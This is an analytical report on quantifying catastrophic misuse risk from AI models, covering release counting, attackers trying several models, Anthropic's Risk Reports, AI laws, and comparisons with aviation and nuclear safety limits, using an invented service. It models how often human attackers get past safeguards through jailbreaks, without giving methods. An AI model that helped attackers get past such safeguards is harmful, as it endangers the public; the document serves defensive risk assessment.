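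*Behold Mythos!* gives the month for Mythos Preview. The November date for Anthropic is inferred from the earliest retirement date, which the company usually sets a year after launch. If models launched together count as one release, Anthropic made at least 13 releases and OpenAI at least 10. If Google, Moonshot and all other developers brought the total to 60, the same limit would allow a risk of 0.6% a year and almost 6% over ten years.

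However, many of these models are too weak to use up their allowance. In February, Anthropic judged that its less capable models, including Haiku 4.5, would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. A count of only the releases that could seriously help an attacker would be lower.

### What counts as a release

The total also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI updated at least four models in 2026 without changing their version numbers, and including these would raise its count from 10 to 14. Most of these updates concerned tone and style, but even small updates may be worth counting. One update to o4-mini was meant only to improve the length of the model's answers, but OpenAI withdrew it in June 2025, after less than a week, because its automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

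It would be more useful to count a new release whenever a change could affect how often the safeguards fail, who can use the model, or what it can do for them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would then count as two releases, even though they launched together. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as the public version with safeguards. When a request touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, Fable 5 may refuse or pass it to a less capable model. The two versions therefore need separate failure rates, and they also have different users. GPT-6 Astra would also count as two releases, because OpenAI offered it to selected customers before making it broadly available, which gave many more potential attackers access.

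By the same rule, a new product surface (another app or platform where people can use an existing model) counts if the safeguards or the model's capabilities differ there. In 2026 Anthropic brought Claude to PowerPoint and Slack, among other places. It sends identical test prompts through Amazon's platform, Google's and its own to check that its classifiers work consistently.

Some users of a release may not face the standard safeguards. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers, and a few hundred other people had exemptions in February. Mistakes can create larger gaps, such as the eleven-month gap in filtering that The Next Web reported. That gap did not start or end with a launch, so an analyst who estimated each release's risk from its standard safeguards would have missed it.

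Internal use is harder to classify. Outsiders can't query a model that a company runs only for its own staff, so it should add little misuse risk unless an employee abuses it or someone steals it. But such a model may be the company's strongest. Zvi discusses "Model 2", which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not plan to release it. A count of only public launches would leave it out.

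### Attackers who choose among models

Adding up the risk of separate releases or developers can count the same attacker several times. Suppose five developers each run a service like the invented one, and an attacker makes 500 tries on each. If the chances of a bypass are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.394)^5 = 92%

If each developer assumes that 20 attackers make 500 tries on its own model, each will report a yearly risk of 0.08%, and the five figures add up to 0.39%. Whether that total is right depends on who the attackers are:

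| Attackers | Chance that each gets a bypass | True yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 20 for each model | 39% | 0.39% |
| The same 20 people, with 500 tries on each model | 92% | 0.18% |
| The same 20 people, with 500 tries in total | 39% | 0.08% |

The second and third rows assume, as in the main example, that a further bypass doesn't help someone who already has one. The sum is correct in the first row, about twice the correct figure in the second and five times the correct figure in the third. The developers can't tell from their own records which row applies, because none of them can see whether a banned user has gone to a competitor.

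The 92% also depends on the models having different weaknesses. If the same jailbreaks worked on all five, an attacker who failed on one model would gain nothing by trying the others, and the chance would stay at 39%.

When safeguards differ in strength, the weakest matter most. Suppose four models each give an attacker a 5% chance of a bypass and a fifth gives a 95% chance. An attacker who tries all five has a 96% chance of bypassing at least one. Making the first four impossible to bypass would lower that chance only to 95%. The fifth model would help attackers less if it were much less capable than the others, so a full calculation needs the uplift from each model as well as its bypass rate.

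Some evidence suggests that people who misuse AI do not all use the newest models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations, from fraud to biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, and the cases include only misuse that Anthropic caught, so the pattern may not last. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that an old release's risk disappears as soon as a better model comes out.

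### Small marginal risks and a large total

If attackers can choose among models, each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. If the 20 attackers each make 500 tries on each of five models, the yearly risk is 0.184%. If one developer shut down, each attacker would still have an 86% chance of a bypass on the other four models, and the yearly risk would be 0.173%. The developer's marginal risk is the difference, about 0.01%. That is roughly an eighth of the 0.08% it would report if it considered only its own service.

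All five developers could make the same calculation and get the same answer. Their marginal risks would add up to 0.05%, but the attackers cause a total risk of 0.18%. Adding up the separate yearly figures instead gives 0.39%, which overstates the total. Dividing the total equally would assign each developer 0.037%, more than three times its marginal risk.

The same numbers show why a developer might feel it can do little alone. If one of the five made its safeguards ten times as reliable, the total would fall by about 5%, compared with 76% if all five did.

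### What Anthropic's Risk Reports cover

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report assesses the company's activities as a whole, across all its models, including those that run only internally, instead of assessing a single model. For each threat, it judges both the marginal risk and the "absolute" risk, Anthropic's term for the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company gave both risks the same verbal rating.

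In the five-developer example, the marginal risk would be 0.01% and the absolute risk 0.18%. The absolute risk equals the true total only because the five developers are identical. If the other four had no safeguards, all 20 attackers would get through somewhere, and the true total would be 0.2%. The careful developer's marginal risk would then be zero because every attacker could succeed using another developer's model, but its absolute risk would still be 0.18%. Absolute risk is calculated as if every developer behaved alike, which prevents a developer from using others' bad practices as an excuse but doesn't show how much danger the public faces.

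Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. The calculation with five developers supports part of this argument, since one company's efforts barely change the total risk. But every company can reason this way, and if they all do, the total risk will not fall.

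The policy puts some limits on the argument. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. If the industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on its marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also discuss how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Risk Reports as a welcome gain in transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

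Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than at every launch. Each report must cover all the models that are public on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It must cover internal models only if they pose much greater risks of misaligned behavior or automated research than models in earlier reports, so it could leave out an internal model that was dangerous only if misused. The August report covered the period to July 15 and came out on August 14, so it did not have to include Opus 5, which launched on July 24. Anthropic had made five more releases by mid-November. Its policy partly fills such gaps by requiring a separate analysis whenever it launches a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed in public.

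A company-wide assessment still leaves out some of the company's effect on total risk. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it may help other developers build powerful models sooner, because they can train on Claude's answers, learn from leaked information or attract investment because of Anthropic's success. Those developers may have weaker safeguards. Anthropic called this a meaningful caveat to its conclusions but was unsure whether faster progress raises or lowers overall risk.

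### Matching the scope to the decision

A risk figure per release is useful for a launch decision, because the developer can still delay the model or strengthen its safeguards. But the developer also needs to know what the risk would be without the launch. Suppose a new model would carry a yearly risk of 0.10% and replace one that carries 0.08%. Over six months, the new model would carry a risk of 0.05% and the old one 0.04%, so the launch adds 0.01 percentage points. If the old model stays available, attackers can try both, and the launch may add more.

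A company-wide figure is better for judging how a developer manages its risk over time. It includes old models, exempt users and internal systems, and a company can't lower the figure by splitting the same exposure into more releases. It can still mislead when people compare companies. A careful developer with many users may have a higher total than a careless one with few, because more attackers try its models.

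Only an industry-wide figure shows how much risk AI misuse poses to the public. No developer can calculate it properly alone, because that requires data from every major developer and some way to recognize attackers who move between services. Anthropic suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. These third parties could also check whether several developers had counted the same attackers.

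## Comparing a risk figure with a risk tolerance

The invented service has a catastrophe risk of about 0.08% a year. Whether that is low enough depends on the risk tolerance, which is the level of risk that a developer, a regulator or society has said it will accept. Setting a tolerance requires value judgments that no calculation can settle. Comparing a figure with an existing tolerance is simpler, but people easily get it wrong because two numbers can look comparable even when their units differ.

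### Matching the estimate to the limit

Suppose the service's developer has promised to keep "the risk of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000". Before comparing a risk figure with this promise, an analyst should write out the event, denominator, period and baseline it assumes. The full version might be that, compared with a world without AI, all the company's models together will add no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance, in any one year, of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people.

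Next, the analyst converts the estimate into the units of the promise. Here the 0.08% already matches, since it is a yearly figure for the whole service and counts only added risk. It is below the limit of 0.1%. But the original wording left the period open, and the answer depends on it:

| Period the promise covers | Matching estimate | Below 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| One release, lasting six months | 0.04% | Yes |
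| One year | 0.08% | Yes |
| Ten years | 0.8% | No |

Converting the estimate is safer than converting the limit. If the developer replaced its yearly limit with a fixed limit per query, the yearly risk it allowed would double whenever its traffic doubled.

The risk figure and the tolerance should cover the same events as well as the same period. The 0.08% counts only catastrophes that kill a million people, so it would be too low if the promise covered every attack that kills more than 50. If there were 30 smaller attacks for each of those catastrophes, the figure to compare with the promise would be about 2.4% a year.

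*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a limit should also be stricter when it covers fewer kinds of event. US rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is almost the same as the old total of 90 in a million. An AI developer that set separate limits of 1 in 1,000 each for biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks would be accepting a total risk of about 3 in 1,000.

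Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in risk over the baseline in absolute terms. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a promise to raise a risk "by no more than 5%" would allow many more additional deaths if the risk were heart attacks. They also note that the period a tolerance covers can be too short to include the harm people worry about. A limit on deaths within 12 months suits a company's yearly planning, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop.

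The last step before the comparison is to carry the uncertainty through. Suppose the developer's analysts put a 90% range of 0.008% to 0.8% around their central estimate of 0.08%. That is only a little wider than the ranges Righetti gave for the annual probability of a bioterrorist epidemic. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, the developer can get three different results:

| Figure compared with the limit of 0.1% | Value | Result |
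|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.08% | Passes |
| Mean | 0.21% | Fails |
| Top of the 90% range | 0.8% | Fails |

There is a 43% chance that the true risk is above the limit, even though the central estimate is below it. To be 95% sure of meeting the limit, the developer would need a central estimate of 0.01%, about an eighth of the present one.

The mean is the best single estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, because someone who is unsure of a rate should average over the rates it might be. A cautious regulator might prefer the top of the range. Either choice is defensible if the tolerance specifies it in advance. Otherwise, the developer can wait for the results and choose whichever figure meets the tolerance.

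### What AI laws and policies specify

Few AI rules give an analyst enough information to carry out this procedure. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists exclusions, including risks from information that is already public.

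New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, originally used a different term. Lawmakers amended the act in March 2026, and it now has the same definition as California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Both laws specify how severe a risk must be but are vague about how probable. They don't specify whether a 0.08% yearly chance of a million deaths is "material", or over what period to judge it. A 1% chance of killing 60 people and a 1% chance of killing a million would both fall into the same category. The definition determines which risks a developer has to assess and report and doesn't set a maximum, so this vagueness is less of a defect than it seems. But quoting "50 deaths or $1 billion" as California's risk tolerance mistakes the size of an event for a limit on its probability.

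Material contribution also differs from uplift. If an attacker did much of the work with a model but would have succeeded without it, the model arguably "materially contributed" to the deaths. The invented service's 0.08% figure excludes that attack because the model did not raise the attacker's chance of success.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a full risk figure. Developers that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. They then set their own risk tiers and justify the level of risk they accept. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. The code does not set a numerical limit that applies to every developer.

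The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. Its threshold for deaths is many times higher than California's, so a developer could use the same forecasts to report a low risk of harm under OpenAI's definition and a much higher risk under California's.

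Anthropic has moved away from promising a particular level of risk. As GovAI explains, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". The company committed to pausing if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0 changed the policy substantially in February 2026, and Anthropic lists version 3.4, in effect since July, as current. The company's Risk Reports now describe each risk in words.

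The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is mostly about who should check the safeguards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The passages quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mention cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but don't specify a severity, probability or time period.

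The companies have since agreed to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) gives no unit for this commitment in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could still choose a unit.

| Rule or policy | Severity | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
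| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California's | Same as California's | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer estimates it | Developer estimates it and sets its own tiers | No common period |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Sufficiently" minimized | None |
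| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic harm, judged threat by threat | Described in words | Reports every three to six months |
| White House Accord | None in the four layers | None in the four layers | None in the four layers |

Under the Accord, auditors will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". They can do this without a risk tolerance, but it doesn't establish whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The invented service's safeguards could block 99.9% of prohibited requests, exactly as their designers intended, and the yearly risk of catastrophe would still be 0.08%.

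The missing numbers would matter more if governments gained the power to block models. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for lawmakers, Anthropic (2026) suggests that developers should publish the risk that remains after safeguards and independent evaluators should say whether they agree. As one option, an agency could fine a developer or stop it from releasing more models if either assessment found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Two evaluators could both accept the 0.08% figure and still disagree about whether that risk was significant.

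### Flight hours, reactor-years and rocket launches

Regulators in older industries do use numbers to judge risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the aviation, UK nuclear and rocket figures below. The reactor-core figure is a benchmark that the US nuclear regulator uses alongside its broader safety goals.

| Industry | Event | Limit or benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
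| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US rocket launches | Casualties among the public, on average | 1 in 10,000 per launch |

The units follow from how each danger arises. An aircraft can crash only while it is flying, a reactor runs for months at a time, and a rocket threatens the public for a few minutes.

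The figure of 1 in 10,000 appears three times with a different meaning each time. In the UK nuclear row it is one person's chance of dying. In the US nuclear row it is the chance of wrecking a reactor, which may hurt nobody if the containment building holds. For rockets it is an expected number of casualties, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person counts the same as a 1 in a million chance of injuring 100.

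The UK nuclear row has two limits because British regulators divide risks into three bands. Operators must not run risks in the top band and need to do little more about those in the bottom band. They must make risks in the middle band "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the invented service were in the middle band, and regulators valued each death avoided at $10 million. Closing accounts quickly enough to cut expected deaths from 790 to 280 would be worth $5.1 billion a year, so the developer would have to do it even if it cost somewhat more than that. Koessler and colleagues report that critics consider the rule vague and say it can stifle innovation.

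### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has two units for a single kind of equipment. It applies to safety functions, such as a device that shuts off a boiler when the pressure gets too high. If the device has to act no more than once a year, engineers rate it by its chance of failing when needed. If it has to act more often, or all the time, they rate it by dangerous failures per hour. Each scale has four safety integrity levels, of which the fourth is the strictest:

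| Safety integrity level | Rarely used: chance of failure per demand | Frequently used: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

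The two scales agree when a device faces one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so a device that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and faces one demand a year will fail about once in 10 million hours. Each of those failure rates is the boundary between levels 2 and 3 on its own scale. When demands are more frequent, the chance of failure per demand no longer shows how often the device fails.

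An AI safeguard that fails on 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests would be at the strictest end of level 2 on the first scale. But the invented service receives 1,000 such requests a day, so the second scale applies. The safeguard would have an average of one failure a day, or about 0.04 per hour, which is more than 4,000 times the highest rate allowed at level 1.

Most bad answers go to people who do nothing with them, so it might be fairer to count only bypasses by determined attackers as dangerous failures. These happen about 8 times a year, or 0.0009 times per hour, which is still 90 times the level 1 limit. The standard was not written for chatbots, and no regulator requires a developer to meet it. Its rule for choosing a unit is still useful, because a failure rate per demand is informative only if the reader also knows how often the demands come.

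### One in a billion per query

Exposure is the first problem with a developer comparing the invented service's rate of prohibited help, 1 query in a billion, to the rate of catastrophic failure that aviation regulators accept, one in a billion flight hours. At that rate, an aircraft fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would have one catastrophic failure every ten years on average. The service handles a billion queries a day, so it gives prohibited help about 365 times a year.

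The aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour also applies to a single type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. Europe's aviation regulator explains in its guidance that serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one accident from these causes in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which is 1 in a billion. Comparing a safeguard's total failure rate with this limit means comparing it with about a hundredth of the rate allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together.

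The events differ even more, this time in the service's favor, because a bad answer is usually much less harmful than a crash. The service gives about 460,000 bad answers for every catastrophe, and most of them hurt nobody.

Even when both risks are expressed as catastrophes per hour, the comparison depends on which hours are counted. The service causes one catastrophe in about 1,270 years, or 11 million hours of operation, which makes it about 90 times worse than the aviation limit. But an hour of operation covers millions of users, while an hour of flight covers one aircraft. If each query counts as a minute of use, people use the service for about 6 billion hours a year, and it causes one catastrophe in 8 trillion hours of use, which makes it almost 8,000 times better than the aviation limit.

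Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but neither is useful for judging the service. A flight hour is a sensible unit because most of the people who could die in a crash are on board and chose to fly. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the AI, and more use by others does not protect them.

### Individual and societal risk

Another comparison avoids these problems but leads to an even more misleading result. Spread over a world population of about 8 billion, the service's 790 expected deaths come to

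790 / 8,000,000,000 = about 1 in 10 million per person per year

The Health and Safety Executive, the UK's safety regulator, regards a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". The service appears ten times safer than it needs to be.

The HSE's figure is a limit on individual risk, the chance that a particular person will die. Regulators separately limit societal risk, the chance that a single event will kill many people. Suppose two factories each have 1,000 neighbors. One kills a single neighbor, chosen at random, every 1,000 years on average. The other has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing all of them. In both cases, each neighbor faces a yearly risk of 1 in a million and the expected number of deaths is the same, but only the second factory could kill many people in a single event.

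For societal risk, the HSE has proposed treating an industrial site as intolerable if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The invented service has a 1 in 1,270 chance a year of killing a million people. That is about four times the limit, without allowing for a death toll 20,000 times as large.

Regulators often make that allowance with an F/N diagram, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A common rule is that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Extending the HSE's limit in this way gives

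1/5,000 × 50/1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million per year

By this measure, the service's risk is almost 80,000 times the limit. The HSE did not design its limit for events of that size, so the exact factor means little, but the risk would exceed any plausible extension of the limit to such events.

| Test | Limit per year | Invented service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, averaged over the world | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | Passes |
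| Accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,270 | Fails |
| Same limit, extended to a million deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,270 | Fails |

Dividing by the world's population makes almost any risk look small. A yearly individual limit of 1 in a million would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, equivalent to one catastrophe that kills a million people every 125 years. The HSE avoids some of this dilution because it considers a person who lives near the hazard rather than the average citizen. If the attackers in the example always chose the same city of 10 million people, each resident would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000. That is nearly 80 times the broadly acceptable level, although the world average would still be 1 in 10 million.

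Countries agree much more closely about individual risk than about societal risk. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators use 1 in a million a year for individuals, apparently because they copied it from one another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million a year in British rules on transporting dangerous substances to 1 in 100 billion a year in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Choosing between these limits for AI can therefore change the standard by a factor of 100,000. In this example the choice wouldn't matter, because the British rules treat even a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable.

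### Whether industrial limits suit deliberate attacks

The HSE set its limit for accidents at industrial sites, so one can reasonably question whether a similar limit should apply to an AI company whose customers might commit murder. The argument for applying it is that a death is as great a loss whether an accident or a crime causes it. If a society won't accept more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of a chemical plant accident killing 50 people, it would be strange to accept a greater chance of an attack killing a million because a criminal was involved.

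The limit is for one site, however, and a country has many. A thousand sites exactly at the limit would together cause an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years on average. Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so a regulator could give each a larger share of the total risk. But an accident at a chemical plant can kill only people nearby, while an epidemic can spread anywhere. The plant's neighbors may also get jobs or tax revenue in return for the risk, and many of the people killed in an AI-assisted attack might get nothing comparable.

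The larger difficulty is estimating the frequency. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a valve fails from records of similar valves. Past records are a weaker guide to attacks, because attackers look for the weakest point in a system and may share what they learn, and the number of people who try can rise after one success. IEC 61508 treats deliberate interference as a separate problem and calls for an analysis of security threats as well if designers can foresee it.

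The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced the same question when it adopted safety goals in 1986. It left out sabotage because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. For security, it instead specifies the size, weapons and skills of an attacking group that power plants must be able to stop, so nobody has to estimate how many such groups exist.

An AI regulator could similarly set a tolerance per determined attacker, for example by requiring that a skilled person with $30,000 and 50 hours have no more than a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. The invented service, at 39%, would fail. Evaluators can test a requirement like this before launch, which they can't do with a limit on deaths per year. But it leaves the total risk unknown, and a 5% chance per attacker would be alarming if there were thousands of attackers. Someone would still need a yearly figure, however rough, to choose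 the 5%.

### The argument over numerical tolerances

In a GovAI paper, Koessler and colleagues say they think AI companies and regulators should start setting numerical limits on risk but should not yet base decisions on those limits alone. They start from the fact that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model. A company that doesn't state this level has still chosen one, but outsiders can't object to it.

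Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. These are easier to test, but Koessler and colleagues observed that companies tended to set them based on whether a capability could cause great harm, without considering how likely the harm was. A company could then be far stricter about one threat than another without meaning to. A limit in deaths per year would apply to biological attacks and cyberattacks alike, so the company could spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm.

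Setting a numerical tolerance in advance also makes it harder for a company to see the estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It lets the company find the cheapest way to meet the tolerance, whereas a rule prescribing particular safeguards might soon be out of date.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. In Righetti's later model of bioterrorism with a hypothetical AI, the 90% range for the annual probability ran from 0.15% to 12.75%. Tolerances of 1% and 10% would both fall inside that range.

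A tolerance can still be useful when the risk estimate has a wide range. If the limit were 1 in 100 million, Righetti's whole range would be far above it, and a better estimate would not change the conclusion. The range is a problem only when the limit falls within it. A regulator could then ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards instead of arguing about the central figure.

The objection that a limit rewards low estimates is harder to answer. A company that needs a figure below 0.1% can adjust many uncertain inputs, and the result will look scientific. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different experts to judge each step of an attack so that no one can steer the total. But experts who each see a single step may not allow for the links between steps, so the total could come out too low even if everyone was honest.

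Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the risk tolerance. They describe three ways to set it: look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copy another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Maritime regulators have tried the third, using revenue to measure benefit. That approach would work badly for AI because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery, and the people who benefit may not be the ones at risk.

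One compromise is to use numerical limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk it could accept, model how attacks might happen, and work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level without better safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would depend on tests of the model, which are more reliable than estimates of deaths. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to cancel the launch.

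This seems a sensible use of a weak estimate, but it works only if the company publishes the number. Anthropic's original policy had the same structure, with capability levels and safeguards that were supposed to keep risk acceptable. The policy described the acceptable level in words, so outsiders could check whether the company had put the safeguards in place, but not whether they were strong enough.

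## Choosing, reporting and checking the unit

Different decisions need different units. An engineer tuning a classifier needs to compare two versions within hours and can't wait for an estimate of deaths per year. A block rate is of little use to a government that wants to compare AI misuse with pandemics or dam failures. Each unit also leaves something out, so a developer can improve the figure without making anyone safer.

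| Decision | Unit | What it hides | How the figure can improve without less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a classifier | Per query | How many prohibited requests arrive, and from whom | More harmless traffic, or easier test requests |
| Judging whether safeguards deter attackers | Per determined attacker | How many attackers there are | Weaker or less patient red-teamers |
| Launching a model | Per release | How many releases there are, and how long old ones stay available | More frequent releases |
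| Setting a public tolerance, or comparing with other dangers | Per year | Short periods of high risk | A higher death toll before an event counts |

Engineers can keep harmless traffic from affecting the failure rate by measuring failures per prohibited request, but the rate still depends on which requests they test. If safeguards fail on 10 of 1,000 hard requests, adding 9,000 easy ones that they always block lowers the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Engineers comparing two versions of a classifier should therefore test both on the same requests.

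Engineers also need to know how much harm a lower failure rate would prevent, and at what rate of extra refusals. Suppose a stricter setting halved the invented service's failure rate to 1 in 2,000 but refused another 0.05% of all traffic. An attacker's chance of a bypass would fall from 39% to 22%, and expected deaths would fall from 790 to 440 a year. The service would also refuse 500,000 more queries a day, nearly all of them harmless. That is about half a million extra refusals for each expected death avoided.

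A would-be attacker wants to know whether trying is worth the effort, and a per-attacker figure is the closest measure of that. A developer can lower the figure by giving red-teamers less time. With 100 tries instead of 500, the 39% becomes 9.5%. Defining "attacker" broadly also lowers it. If the developer added 1,000 curious people who each try once to the 20 determined attackers, the average chance of a bypass would be 0.9%, but the 20 would be as dangerous as before.

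A month of high risk can have little effect on the annual figure. If the invented service lost its safeguards for a month in which a twelfth of the year's attackers were active, the yearly risk would rise only from 0.079% to 0.089%. The definition of the event can change the figure even more. Every catastrophe in the example kills a million people, so a developer that counted only attacks with at least 2 million deaths could report a risk of zero.

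The simplest way to catch a false improvement is to recalculate expected deaths per year. Extra harmless traffic, easier test requests and more frequent releases all leave the 790 unchanged, whereas closing accounts faster lowers it. But this check won't detect when attackers move to a competitor, which lowers the developer's figure without making the public safer.

### A reporting template

A useful report states the five parts of the figure and gives enough of the calculation for someone else to repeat it. For the invented service, a developer could write:

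| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An attack that kills about a million people |
| Denominator | The whole service, with every model and every group of users |
| Period | Twelve months |
| Conditions | Safeguards run on all traffic, attackers work alone, tries are independent, and one useful answer is enough for a bypass |
| Baseline | The same attackers without the AI |
| Conversion chain | 20 attackers × 39% × 1/10,000 = 0.08% a year; 0.08% × 1 million = 790 deaths |
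| 90% range | 0.008% to 0.7% a year; 50 to 9,000 deaths |
| Input that moves the result most | Added chance of catastrophe per bypass |
| Assumption that moves the result most | One useful answer is enough for a bypass |

The ranges are calculated from the inputs below, which are fictional, like the rest of the service. The calculation treats the inputs as independent and lognormally distributed. The last column shows the results of changing one input at a time.

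| Input | Central value | 90% range | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per prohibited request | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 | 440 to 1,300 |
| Tries per attacker | 500 | 200 to 1,250 | 360 to 1,400 |
| Attackers per year | 20 | 5 to 80 | 200 to 3,100 |
| Added chance of catastrophe per bypass | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 160 to 3,900 |
| Deaths per catastrophe | 1 million | 300,000 to 3 million | 240 to 2,400 |

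The added chance of catastrophe affects the result most here, but there is little real evidence about it, while the failure rate, which a developer can measure best, affects the result least. In its September threat report, Anthropic tries to gauge how much AI helped the people behind each misuse case from the speed, scale and depth of what they did. This is informative about fraud and hacking, but nobody can convert it into a probability that an attack succeeds.

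Giving a range for each input doesn't account for errors in the structure of the chain. Expected deaths would be practically zero if an attacker needed 30 useful answers and had to get each one separately, but 2,000 if one universal jailbreak reached all 20 attackers. A developer that isn't sure which assumption is closer to the truth should report both results.

### What "very low but not negligible" could mean

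In February 2026, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The threat it had in mind was individuals or small groups with limited resources. The same template shows how much of a risk figure the rating provides:

| Line | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| Event | Catastrophic harm, with no minimum death toll |
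| Denominator | All the company's models |
| Period | None |
| Conditions | Attackers probably need help over weeks or months |
| Baseline | Other developers' systems, with the same rating for an industry of companies like Anthropic |
| Probability | None |

Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms as severe as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It also quotes an estimate that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. If an attack would kill 10 million people, an annual probability of 1 in a million would mean 10 expected deaths a year, 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000, and 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000. A reasonable person could call any of these probabilities very low but not negligible.

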